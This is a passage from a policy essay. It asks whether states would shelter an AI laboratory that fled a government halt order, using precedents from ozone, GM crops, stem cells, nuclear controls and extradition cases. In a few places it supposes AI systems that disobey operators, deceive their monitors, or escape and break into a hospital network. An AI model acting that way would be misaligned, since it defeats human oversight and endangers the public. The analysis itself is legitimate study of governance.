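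Foreign leaders were also speaking for customers who had lost a product and wanted it back, and they mostly pursued this by negotiating with Washington. A host state, by contrast, would have to defy Washington to take in the laboratory. The leaders' requests still suggest that they were not very frightened of the model, since frightened governments might have asked for the evidence before they asked for access.

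But the danger at issue was misuse. Regnier could answer it by saying that Europe was trustworthy, since a hacking tool is less worrying when an ally has it. That answer would be useless against a system that disobeys its operators, whoever they are. The Hugging Face breach also came a month later, so Europeans who dismissed the June order might have taken a warning about loss of control more seriously in August.

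Many of the critics were American allies, which may have complained more loudly than governments such as Russia's or Iran's because they had expected better treatment. But allies also had the most reason to give Washington the benefit of the doubt. If even they talked about a kill switch, Moscow or Beijing would probably be more suspicious of a halt order that came with as little explanation.

A halt order could avoid the complaint about nationality by binding everyone, but not the complaint about dependence. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that a company already sells to outsiders, so an order under it could cut off foreign customers as suddenly as Lutnick did. Their governments would again hear from the company first unless Washington had briefed them. A founder seeking shelter could repeat much of Anthropic's June statement, and would also benefit from Washington having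 backed down last time.

How much weight a host should give that precedent depends on why Washington lifted the controls. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic says, the government had stopped a model that was no more dangerous than others on the market, and hosts should expect it to do this again. Suppose the trusting host in the earlier example, which thought Washington would stop 5 percent of safe systems, raised that invented figure to 20 percent. After the next order, its estimate of the chance that the system was dangerous would be 31 percent instead of 64. It would still refuse the team, but weaker pressure or a better offer would now change its mind. If Washington lifted the controls because the new filter had solved a real problem, the host has much less reason to revise the figure.

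## Earlier disputes in which states disagreed about a danger

The June order lasted eighteen days, too short to show whether foreign governments would have changed their minds about Fable 5. Other disputes about a danger have run for years, long enough for the evidence to improve and for governments to reverse their positions. Four of these, over the ozone layer, genetically modified crops, embryonic stem cells and nuclear technology, are relevant to a halt order. In each, a government had to decide whether to accept another's claim that something was dangerous or wrong when agreeing would mean giving something up.

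### Ozone: American caution and European suspicion

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists in California, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and later tried to persuade the European Community to do the same.

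The Europeans had reason to suspect American motives. Sunstein (2007) points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that when Washington proposed an international ban on CFC spray cans in 1983, it was asking others to bear a cost that American companies had already paid. European leaders accused the Americans of "scare-mongering". In September 1986 DuPont, an American company that was the world's largest CFC producer, dropped its opposition to international limits. European officials guessed that American firms had secretly developed substitutes and that the Reagan administration wanted a treaty to create a market for them.

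They were partly right. DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. In 1980 it also patented a way to make the leading substitute, Dialogue Earth reports. But it then stopped the research, because customers would not pay more while CFCs were on sale. According to Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, the company needed no secret breakthrough to profit from a treaty. It made little money on CFCs and expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont therefore had a financial reason to support the restrictions that scientists and environmental groups wanted on principle.

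The European Community had its own commercial motive. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the treaty's trade clauses for the United States, recalled in an oral history interview with the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) that European firms exported about 40 percent of their CFCs. The Europeans wanted the treaty to limit only production. As the limits tightened, their firms could have kept supplying Europe by exporting less, while importing countries ran short. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, describes more blatant industry influence in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), which says his delegation came across an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

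Benedick was describing his opponents, and he presents his own side as the one that followed the science. Reinstein is more convincing about motives because his account flatters neither side. He thought Europe was protecting Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company that did not yet have substitutes, and he called the talks a "quasi-trade negotiation" between officials representing rival firms.

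### What the ozone evidence changed

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998, a compromise between an American proposal to cut 95 percent and a European proposal to freeze output. British researchers had reported a seasonal "hole" in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, but most scientists considered it an anomaly that might have a natural cause, according to Benedick. The models did not predict worldwide ozone losses for at least twenty years at existing emission levels. The Antarctic hole frightened the public and broke the political deadlock before anyone had proved what caused it.

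The proof came in March 1988, when a panel of scientists led by NASA reported that CFCs were causing the Antarctic hole and that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, where most of the governments in the dispute were. According to a Greenpeace position paper, DuPont's chairman had written to US senators on 4 March that the science did not point to "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Less than a week after the panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

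That looks like a case of belief changing conduct, since the company had no better substitute at the end of the month than at the start. But Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes, and that the report only sped up the change. Its managers also expected regulators to act on the findings, and one manager wanted DuPont to announce first and get most of the credit.

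European governments changed their position almost as fast. By June 1990, only three years after the Community had asked for a freeze, the European Commission was complaining that an agreement to end CFC production by 2000 was too slow. Meanwhile, ICI had seen that it too could make money from substitutes. Because the evidence and the commercial interest changed in the same direction at about the same time, nobody can say for certain which of them changed the British government's position.

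A later disagreement shows more clearly how scientific belief and commercial interest worked together. In the early 1990s the Europeans, apart from France, campaigned for an early end to some of the first CFC substitutes, which also damaged ozone, though less. The Americans resisted. Falkner argues that the two sides had swapped positions because of their companies' investments. DuPont had expanded its production of those substitutes, while ICI had gone straight to ones that did not damage ozone. By then both sides accepted the same science, which persuaded them to act, but each still preferred the timetable that suited its own companies.

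The American position also helps explain why a leading state would restrict its own firms. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, through 2165, the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits worth $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country joined, the benefits would be worth $1,373 billion. The agency wanted a treaty, but if American officials believed anything close to these estimates, they had a selfish reason to act that had nothing to do with DuPont. A home state that feared an AI system on its own soil would be in a similar position, and a host could ask whether the halt order would make sense as self-protection alone.

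### India, China and the London fund

Early in the talks, an Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem" that called for a rich man's solution. India and China argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90 percent of its CFCs. The Montreal text gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, but both refused to sign. Their refusal mattered because they had about a third of the world's population and were building CFC factories.

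China did not dispute the danger of ozone depletion. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, quotes a Chinese environmental official who said that the Chinese would "suffer the most" if the ozone layer broke down, but that "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that China would go on making the chemicals responsible. A minister who believed a halt order could make a similar argument for keeping an AI laboratory.

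India was more worried about dependence. Its officials feared "green imperialism", in which rich countries would use an environmental rule to make India rely on chemicals that only Western firms could produce. Many governments now have the same fear about AI. India also had thousands of small businesses that used CFCs, and its environment ministry thought converting them would be expensive and unpopular.

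The parties to the Montreal Protocol met in London in June 1990 to revise it. They created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs and promised to help them get the new technology. Margaret Thatcher offered at least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if other large consumers joined. UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that the Indian delegate called the original text discriminatory, but said the changes met many of India's concerns and promised to recommend signing. China's delegate promised to recommend ratification. India joined in 1992, according to NRDC's *Implementing the Kigali Amendment*. By the late 1990s the fund had paid out $876 million to 110 developing countries, although India was unhappy with its share (India Environment Portal's *Ozone protection*).

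The technology-transfer terms were weaker than they sounded. Pfluger writes that the amended treaty required rich countries to transfer the best substitutes. But Maxwell and Briscoe say that the agreement lacked detail on how to carry out the transfer, and that governments had rejected compulsory licensing, a decision that protected DuPont. One delegate from a developing country complained in London that rich countries could pass laws to stop the transfer of harmful technology but claimed they could not guarantee the transfer of safe technology. A government that gave up a frontier laboratory in return for "access to AI" might make the same complaint a few years later.

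The protocol also penalized countries that stayed outside it by banning trade in CFCs with them and allowing for later restrictions on products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Reinstein told ADST that the aim was to convince countries such as South Korea that they would not profit by staying out. DuPont had warned that if too few countries joined, manufacturers would move production to those that had not signed, a problem close to that of a fleeing laboratory. Countries outside the treaty could avoid the penalties by showing that they were taking equivalent measures, as Colombia did for a time. A home state could offer a host the same choice between sending the team back and putting the team's system under equivalent controls.

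Both governments joined because the terms improved between 1987 and 1990, not because they had changed their minds about the chemistry. This episode supports the view that interests decide. Suspicion of Western motives continued after the deal. Years later, when the United States wanted the protocol to cover the main CFC substitutes because they warm the climate, a commentator in The Hindu wrote that history suggested the West's proposal was "not solely driven by noble intentions". India eventually accepted those limits too.

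### Europe and genetically modified crops

In the dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops, Europe was cautious and the United States suspected its motives. From late 1998 the European Union stopped approving new GM products. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block approvals until the Union had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. They argued that scientists did not yet know the long-term effects on health and on wild plants. European voters also had little faith in official reassurances, because British ministers had insisted that beef was safe until 1996, when they admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people.

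The United States grew most of the world's GM crops, and its maize growers said the delay cost them about $300 million a year. Many Americans thought Europe was protecting its farmers, but protectionism does not easily explain why European companies that sold GM seeds, such as Syngenta, were also waiting for approvals. Europe's imports are better evidence of self-interest. Throughout the freeze, its livestock farmers imported GM soya for feed under a 1996 approval, because they depended on it. Europe was thus strictest about the GM products it could restrict at little economic cost.

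The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003 about the European Union's restrictions on GM products. Three years later a panel ruled that the Union had unduly delayed approvals, and that six member countries had banned products without an adequate risk assessment, even though the Union's own scientists had cleared them. Europe had lost the hormone case over the same requirement. The panel did not rule on whether GM food was safe, so each side could keep its opinion on that.

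The ruling seems to have changed few minds. The EU had already resumed approving GM products in 2004, once its labelling rules were in place. In 2010 the European Commission summarised 130 research projects, which had found that GM crops were not riskier in themselves than conventionally bred ones. In 2015 the EU allowed its members to ban GM cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them did so in all or part of their territory.

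This case supports the view that fear of a danger can determine policy, but once voters had made up their minds, reassuring studies had little effect on ministers who needed their votes. People in a host country who had been frightened by a breach like the one at Hugging Face might similarly press their leaders to refuse a halted team, regardless of its test results. A foreign warning might have as little effect as those 130 projects did if people there had come to think of AI as a helpful product.

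### Zambia refuses food aid

In 2002 drought left nearly three million Zambians short of food. The United States offered maize, some of it genetically modified. President Levy Mwanawasa refused it, saying that hunger did not justify giving his people "poison". He then sent a team of Zambian scientists and economists to southern Africa, Europe and the United States to examine the question, and in October his government confirmed the refusal. It said there was too little evidence that the grain was safe for people who ate maize at almost every meal. It also feared that farmers would plant some of the grain, which could spread its genes to local maize and endanger exports to Europe.

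Several of Zambia's neighbours had the same worry about exports. Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted the maize on condition that aid agencies milled it first, because milled maize can't be planted. Zambia refused even milled maize, so the worry about exports can't fully explain its refusal, and the government's fear for health was probably sincere.

American officials blamed Europe. In May 2003 President George W. Bush said that European governments were blocking GM crops because of "unfounded, unscientific fears", and that African countries avoided the technology because they were afraid of losing European customers. Zambia heard both sides and sent its own experts to investigate, but it sided with Europe even though most scientific bodies thought the food was safe.

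Of all these episodes, Mwanawasa's refusal is the strongest evidence that a government will turn away something it badly needs because it fears a danger. It also shows why sacrifice should not be treated as proof of good judgment. The refusal caused hardship, but mostly for hungry villagers, and aid agencies reduced it by finding other grain.

Zambia's refusal is a limited guide to how a state would treat a halted AI project, because the product was food and the danger seemed personal and immediate. An AI laboratory in a distant business park would probably frighten people less. Zambia was also disagreeing with the country that said the product was safe, whereas a host that honoured a halt order would be agreeing with the country that said the project was dangerous.

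### Embryonic stem cells and Singapore

The closest precedent for sheltering is the dispute over embryonic stem cells, which was about morality rather than safety. These cells can grow into any type of cell in the body, so researchers hoped to use them to repair damaged organs. To obtain them, scientists at the time had to destroy a human embryo a few days old, which many Americans considered the taking of a life.

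On 9 August 2001 President Bush limited federal money for embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. A line is a population of cells that scientists keep growing in the laboratory. His administration said more than 60 lines qualified, but only about 20 turned out to be usable. Scientists could still create new lines with private money. Critics said Bush was pleasing religious conservatives, and many scientists thought he was sincerely mistaken about the moral status of an early embryo.

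Singapore was then spending heavily to build a biomedical industry and reduce its dependence on electronics. It opened a research campus called Biopolis in 2003 and offered foreign scientists generous funding, good equipment and clear rules. Its bioethics committee recommended allowing licensed research on embryos up to 14 days old, and in 2004 its parliament banned the cloning of human babies. Singapore thus presented itself as a place that regulated this research, but with different limits from America's.

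Singapore attracted well-known scientists. Alan Colman, a British biochemist who had helped to clone Dolly the sheep, joined a stem cell company there in 2002. Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins, two geneticists at the US National Cancer Institute, moved there in 2006 and cited both tighter budgets and the American limits on stem cell research. The scientists' reasons are hard to separate. Colman left a country that permitted the research, so money and opportunity must have mattered more to him than escaping restrictions. Copeland and Jenkins returned to the United States about five years later, after Singapore began to tie more of its research money to industrial results.

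The United States did not punish Singapore for any of this. The two countries signed a free trade agreement in May 2003, and the American list of approved stem cell lines included several from the company Colman had joined. Californian voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, which gave scientists a reason to move to San Diego instead of Singapore. Barack Obama lifted most of the federal limits in 2009. By then researchers in Japan and the United States had learned to turn human skin cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, so the argument over embryos had become much less urgent.

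This case supports the view that a state's interests decide how it responds, but it is an easy test. Singapore had much to gain, nothing to fear from the research and no penalty to expect. It did not need to persuade itself that a danger was small, because the objection was moral and its own committee had reached a different moral conclusion.

Like a halted AI project, the case involved a home state that limited research, scientists who disliked the limits, and a small rich country with money and laboratories. But it differs in the ways that would matter most to a host. Destroying embryos in Singapore did not endanger the public there or in the United States, as an escaped AI system could. The American policy also withheld money instead of stopping the work, so Singapore never had to defy an order. Singapore's behaviour in the Manus case suggests that it would have been far more careful if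 Washington had treated stem cells as a security threat and linked them to trade.

### India and the nuclear rules

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids the rest to acquire them. The five are those that tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. In return, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology.

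Supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty argued that each new nuclear power would make nuclear war more likely. India called the treaty discriminatory and refused to sign, and an Indian minister later spoke of "nuclear apartheid". India was right that the treaty sets different rules for different countries. It also had a strong interest in keeping the option of building a bomb, because it had lost a border war to China in 1962 and China had tested a bomb in 1964.

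In May 1974 India exploded a device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. India called the test peaceful, but few other governments believed this. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main nuclear exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. A 1978 American law blocked fuel for a power station that the United States had built at Tarapur, near Mumbai. France took over the supply in 1982 with Washington's agreement.

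Indian engineers carried on without foreign help, completing a reactor that the Canadians had left unfinished and building more to a similar design. The controls made this programme slower and more expensive but gave its leaders a patriotic argument for funding it. India tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998, and the United States imposed sanctions, most of which it lifted three years later. In 2008 the suppliers agreed to sell India civilian nuclear technology even though it had never signed the treaty. The United States had pressed for this exception, largely because it wanted India as a partner against a rising China.

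India is the best historical support for the containment view. Its government concluded that the Non-Proliferation Treaty protected powerful states, rejected it for decades and built nuclear weapons. If Indian officials saw a halt order the same way, they might take in the AI team and accept sanctions to preserve India's independence.

But India did not dispute that proliferation was dangerous when it rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It generally kept its weapons technology to itself, and its diplomats used that record to win an exception from the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2008. Similarly, India could denounce an American halt order as illegitimate and still decline to shelter the laboratory, citing its own reasons.

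India was also unusual in rejecting the unequal treaty, which almost every other country accepted, including some that had once condemned it. Brazil long refused to join for much the same reason as India, and Argentina objected too. In 1991, after military rule had ended in both countries, they set up a joint agency in which inspectors from each country check the other's nuclear sites. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. China had also attacked the treaty, but it joined in 1992 as one of the five countries entitled to keep their weapons. Inequality bothered these governments less once they could verify what their neighbours were doing, or once the treaty gave them a privileged position.

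Taking in an AI laboratory is easier than building a nuclear arsenal. India needed decades to build its arsenal, while a state that took in a frontier AI team might have a working system within months, so sanctions would have much less time to take effect. A country that feared its neighbours could also regard a nuclear weapon as protection because the weapon stays under its government's control. An AI system that resisted its operators would not offer the same protection.

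### The cases compared

| Dispute | Who saw a danger or a wrong | Motive that others suspected | What moved governments | View it mainly supports | Likeness to a halted AI project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, Europe | United States | A market for American substitutes | Public alarm, measured ozone loss, then profitable substitutes | Danger accepted, with interests setting the pace | Moderate: shared danger, but slow and with substitutes |
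| Ozone, India and China | Industrial countries | Green imperialism | Money, technology and the threat of trade bans | Interests decide | Moderate: hosts could have undone the rule |
| GM crops, Europe | European governments | Protection of farmers | Voters' fears more than the WTO or later studies | Danger accepted, even on weak evidence | Low: a ban on imports |
| GM food aid | Zambia | European influence and export worries | Fear for health | Danger accepted | Low: a refusal of the supplier's assurances |
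| Stem cells | US government | Religious politics | Money and freer rules | Interests decide | High in the movement of scientists, low in the danger |
| Nuclear technology | The five nuclear powers and their allies | Monopoly | Fear of China for India; inspections and gains for most others | Containment for India, interests for most others | Moderate: dangerous know-how and supplier controls |

Belief in the danger changed what states did in the ozone and GM cases, but usually alongside other factors. The ozone evidence was persuasive partly because instruments in many countries recorded the loss, and because the loss was above the doubters' own countries. Still, thirteen years passed between the first warning and the first treaty with binding limits, whereas a minister considering an AI founder's request for shelter would have a few weeks. The GM disputes show that governments can act on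 fear more quickly, although there may be little evidence for the fear.

Accusations of bad motive were common in all four disputes, but they seldom determined the outcome. Europeans who suspected DuPont signed the Montreal Protocol a year later, and India signed it while still worried about green imperialism. The exception is India's rejection of the nuclear treaty, where India also had a strong security interest in having the bomb. A host's talk of containment may therefore be a weaker sign of whether it will take the laboratory than what it would want in return for refusing.

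These cases probably overstate how often states ignore one another's warnings, because historians are less likely to study cases in which states quickly agreed. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments until they understood the risks. Britain's Medical Research Council told its scientists to comply. The American biologists were giving up their own experiments, and they asked for a pause of months. British officials could also consult biologists who had read the same papers.

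## Whether a host would side with the team that fled

When British officials went along with the American biologists in 1974, none of those biologists was asking Britain for laboratory space. A host state's officials would meet the people who broke the order before learning much about the order, and might come to like them.

Sympathy for the team is separate from doubt about the order. A minister who thinks a halt order is nonsense may still find the founders arrogant and expect them to defy his own regulators too. Another who fully believes the warning may feel that the engineers, many of whom had no say in how the company was run, do not deserve to lose their careers or go to prison.

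A host that doubts the order sees no reason to keep the system switched off, but one that only feels sorry for the team could give its members visas and university jobs while locking the weights away or sending them back. That would be nearly as safe as turning the team away, although the engineers would still know how to rebuild the system.

### What extradition law would allow

If the home state wants the people back, it will usually ask for extradition, in which one state hands a suspect to another for trial. Most extradition treaties require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both states, and many require that the crime carry at least a year in prison.

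A request based only on defiance of a halt order would probably fail this test. The AI Kill Switch Act threatens civil fines, so defiance might not be a crime even in the United States. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model, but a company that refuses faces a fine, not prosecution. The host's courts would probably not enforce an American fine either. The US Supreme Court stated the traditional rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another."

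Prosecutors would therefore look for a more ordinary crime. The law gives them some room, because courts usually care more about what the suspect did than what each country calls it. When the United States asked Canada to hand over Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, her lawyers argued that her real offence was breaking American sanctions on Iran, which Canada did not share. In May 2020 a judge in British Columbia let the case continue because the Americans had accused Meng of misleading a bank, and fraud is a crime in Canada too.

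The same approach could be used against an AI team that had lied to investors or copied weights that belonged to the company. It might also be used against a team that took a model abroad without a licence that the Commerce Department had told it to get. Wilful violations of American export law are crimes, and a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress would apply the same criminal penalties to a further set of prohibitions, including for people who help others break them. Many possible hosts have their own export controls, but their judges would have to decide whether these cover model weights.

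Many extradition treaties also let a state refuse to hand over someone whose crime was political, and treason and spying are the clearest examples. Courts apply this political offence exception less readily to ordinary crimes with a political purpose, and English and American courts have traditionally required a link to an uprising. A founder who defies a regulator to keep training a model fits the exception badly, since he looks more like a businessman protecting his company.

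A related rule would suit him better. The European Convention on Extradition of 1957, like many later treaties, requires a state to refuse extradition if it has substantial grounds to believe the request is really meant to punish someone for political opinions. That rule depends on the home state's motive, so a host that sees the order as a pretext already has most of its argument for refusing.

In many countries a minister makes the final decision on extradition, so sympathy can also affect the outcome at that stage. In 2012 the British home secretary, Theresa May, refused to extradite Gary McKinnon to the United States, where prosecutors accused him of breaking into military computers. Hacking was a crime in both countries. McKinnon's supporters had campaigned for him for years, and May cited the risk that he would kill himself.

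The United States has no extradition treaty with China, Russia or the United Arab Emirates, so none of them would be obliged by treaty to hand the team over. A host that disliked the team could still force it out by cancelling its visas.

### What the host could call the team

A host that kept the team would have to justify doing so, and Western allies would be most receptive to the claim that the team were persecuted innovators. A grievance against the home state makes this claim much easier to argue. If the order applied only to one company, whose founder had quarrelled with the president, refusing extradition could look principled. But a government that had signed the Seoul statement, as the Emirates did, could hardly call it persecution to stop a model that deceived people, unless it also disputed the test results.

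A government that sees American policy as containment could make the bolder claim that the team is bringing technology the whole world should share. This would be popular at home, where people would expect jobs and independence, and would be welcomed at a BRICS summit. But other developing countries might ask for the model's weights. If the host refused, it would be withholding technology, as it had accused Washington of doing. If it published the weights, it would give away much of what it had gained and spread any danger the model posed.

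Officials who believe the warning would be more likely to see the team as reckless fugitives who ignored a safety order and now want to continue the experiment in another country. That view is easy to defend in Washington or London. But it could hurt the government politically at home if the country's newspapers have spent years calling American controls a form of containment, because the opposition would accuse the government of doing America's police work.

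### Snowden in Russia

Edward Snowden, the National Security Agency contractor behind the 2013 surveillance leak, was in Hong Kong when US prosecutors charged him with theft and two offences under the Espionage Act. Hong Kong has an extradition agreement with the United States, but its government said that the American request did not fully meet the requirements of Hong Kong law and that it had no basis for stopping him from leaving. This paperwork technicality let the government avoid deciding whether to hand him over. In the same statement, it also asked Washington about reports that American agencies had hacked computers in Hong Kong.

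Snowden flew to Moscow, where he was stuck in the airport for more than a month because Washington had revoked his passport. President Putin said Russia had no extradition treaty with the United States and Snowden was a free man. He also said Snowden could stay only if he stopped harming "our American partners", and compared the affair to shearing a piglet, with a lot of squealing and little wool. Russia granted Snowden a year's asylum in August 2013, and Putin made him a citizen in 2022.

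Putin, a former intelligence officer, showed little sympathy for what Snowden had done. He told the film-maker Oliver Stone that Snowden should have resigned if he disliked his work. But Russia gained a famous witness against the United States. In April 2014 Snowden sent a question about mass surveillance to Putin's televised phone-in, and Putin used it to say that Russia did nothing on that scale. Whether Russia also gained intelligence is disputed, and Snowden says he brought no files with him. The visible consequences for Russia were small. Barack Obama cancelled a summit in Moscow, though he had other reasons too.

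So a host can shelter someone without sharing his beliefs or approving of his conduct. Putin could safely be indifferent, though, because Snowden's files threatened American secrets and nothing in Moscow. A government would take a much greater risk if it ran an AI system without caring why Washington had stopped it.

The United States cancelled Snowden's passport, and he says he was only passing through Russia on his way to Latin America. A home state that cancelled a fleeing team's passports might also strand the team in the country where that state least wanted it to be.

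### Durov in the Emirates

Pavel Durov is a closer match for an AI founder because he brought a company with him. He left Russia in 2014, saying he had refused to give the security service data about Ukrainian protesters. His messaging service, Telegram, settled in Dubai in 2017. In 2021 the Emirates made him a citizen, and the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala and another local fund bought $150 million of Telegram's bonds. Durov praised the country in return for being neutral and easy to do business in. The Emirates jail critics of the government, so a shared belief in free speech is unlikely to be why they welcomed him.

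French authorities reportedly issued a warrant for Durov in March 2024 while investigating crimes committed by Telegram's users, including the distribution of child abuse images. He was living in Dubai and stayed free until August, when he flew to Paris and the police arrested him. The Emirati foreign ministry said it was following the case closely and had asked France to provide him with consular services. It took no public position on the charges.

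A host could treat an AI founder the same way, defending him as a citizen while saying nothing about the halt order. The Emirati constitution forbids the extradition of citizens, so an Emirati passport would rule out extraditing him before anyone had to discuss the danger.

But the passport could not protect Durov in Paris. A judge barred him from leaving France and did not let him return to Dubai until March 2025. Meanwhile, Telegram announced that it would give the authorities suspects' phone numbers and internet addresses in response to valid legal requests. One charge against him was for supplying encryption without declaring it to the French authorities, which few other countries treat as a crime. Dual criminality might have protected him from that charge if France had needed to extradite him. The founders of a halted laboratory would face the same risk of arrest each time they changed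 planes in a country friendly to the home state.

### When a company is in trouble for being careful

Foreign interest in Anthropic during 2026 was partly different, because some of the company's admirers liked its caution. In February the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. The company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. In early March the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, under a power that Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) describes as normally reserved for foreign adversaries. The US government was penalising a developer for insisting on limits, whereas a halt order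 would stop one for taking too much risk.

Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, wrote to Dario Amodei almost at once. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported that he called the Pentagon's action "a clear attempt to intimidate and punish". According to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*, he also praised the company's approach to safety and asked to discuss which safeguards it thought AI needed. However, Khan controls neither visas nor export policy.

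The evidence about the British government is weaker. The Straits Times' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that cited people with knowledge of the plans, and notes that neither the technology department nor Anthropic immediately responded to Reuters. The ideas ranged from a bigger London office to a dual share listing. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* adds that the prime minister's office supported the work and that officials had realised Britain had no home-grown rival to the top American laboratories.

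The plans therefore look more like industrial policy than sympathy for a careful company. Britain was also strengthening its ties with OpenAI, which had signed its own Pentagon contract shortly after Anthropic lost favour. By 18 April Anthropic was growing in London (The National, *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*, 2026), but it already had about 200 employees in Britain and might have expanded anyway.

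In June, after the Commerce Department had restricted two of Anthropic's models, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the European Commission asking it to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*). He offered legal certainty, access to the European market and capital. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* notes that the letter asked only for a review and that the Commission was unlikely to act on it.

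Pröll complained about dependence, but he chose which company to invite based on its values. Although Washington had also blocked or delayed access to OpenAI's newest model, he invited only Anthropic, because it "prioritizes safety over speed". A European official thus cited a company's reputation for caution as a reason to host it, two weeks after Washington had restricted its models on security grounds.

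A host that fears AI might still refuse to honour a halt order, because officials who worry about AI tend to admire laboratories that worry about it too. A laboratory's good reputation is weak evidence of what a particular model does. If a careful laboratory built a system that deceived its monitors, its foreign admirers might be among the last to believe the report. The same officials would probably turn away a laboratory known for haste. Founders who understood this would present themselves as careful and blame the order on politics.

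Even American judges have disagreed about whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its views. In August a federal court in California ruled that one of the Pentagon's two designations of the company as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the designation, and saw no connection with its advocacy of AI safety.

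Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. A foreign ministry could quote the California ruling if it wanted to call the company persecuted, or the Washington ruling if it wanted to stay out of the matter.

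The dispute also lost the United States some trust abroad. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) called it a "hammer blow" to the trustworthiness of American technology. But sympathy for Anthropic gave foreign governments little influence over Washington. Britain asked in June for an exemption from the Commerce Department's order, and Washington refused (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

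These offers are evidence that governments will court a company that has fallen out with Washington. But none of them invited Anthropic to break an order, and courting a company is much easier than hiding it from Washington.

### What would end the sympathy

An accident would probably be the quickest way to turn a host government against the team. If the team's system broke into a hospital network in the host country, few ministers would go on describing the team as persecuted innovators. But the government might still keep the team, at least for a while, because nobody else would know how to find and remove the system's copies. It might also deny that the system was responsible, since admitting it would mean admitting that the home state had been right.

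Published evidence could turn a host against the team even without an accident, especially if it showed that the founders had been dishonest. A message in which a founder tells colleagues to keep a test result from inspectors leaves much less room for argument than the result itself. If the team had also hidden the risk from the host when it applied for visas or public money, it might have committed fraud there. The host could then prosecute the team under its own law without a request from Washington, and dual criminality would no longer matter.

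The host's own scientists might see the problem first, but they could struggle to be heard. In 2014 four doctors at the Karolinska hospital in Stockholm reported that Paolo Macchiarini, a star surgeon whom Sweden had recruited from abroad, had misrepresented the results of his artificial windpipe transplants. An outside investigator agreed with them in 2015, but the head of the Karolinska Institute cleared Macchiarini. He lost his job only in 2016, after a television documentary showed what had happened to his patients, and a Swedish appeals court sentenced him to prison in 2023. The institute had staked its reputation on him, as a government would on a laboratory it had publicly welcomed.

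A host would find it harder to dismiss the halted laboratory's own engineers, since they would know the system best. Some would probably refuse to move, and the host could learn a good deal by asking who had stayed behind and why. If everyone who ran the safety tests had stayed, the host would have reason to question the founders about it.

A host that lost sympathy for the team might still keep the system. By then its own engineers might have learned to run the model, and the government could expel the founders, announce that it had dealt with a reckless foreign team, and keep the weights.
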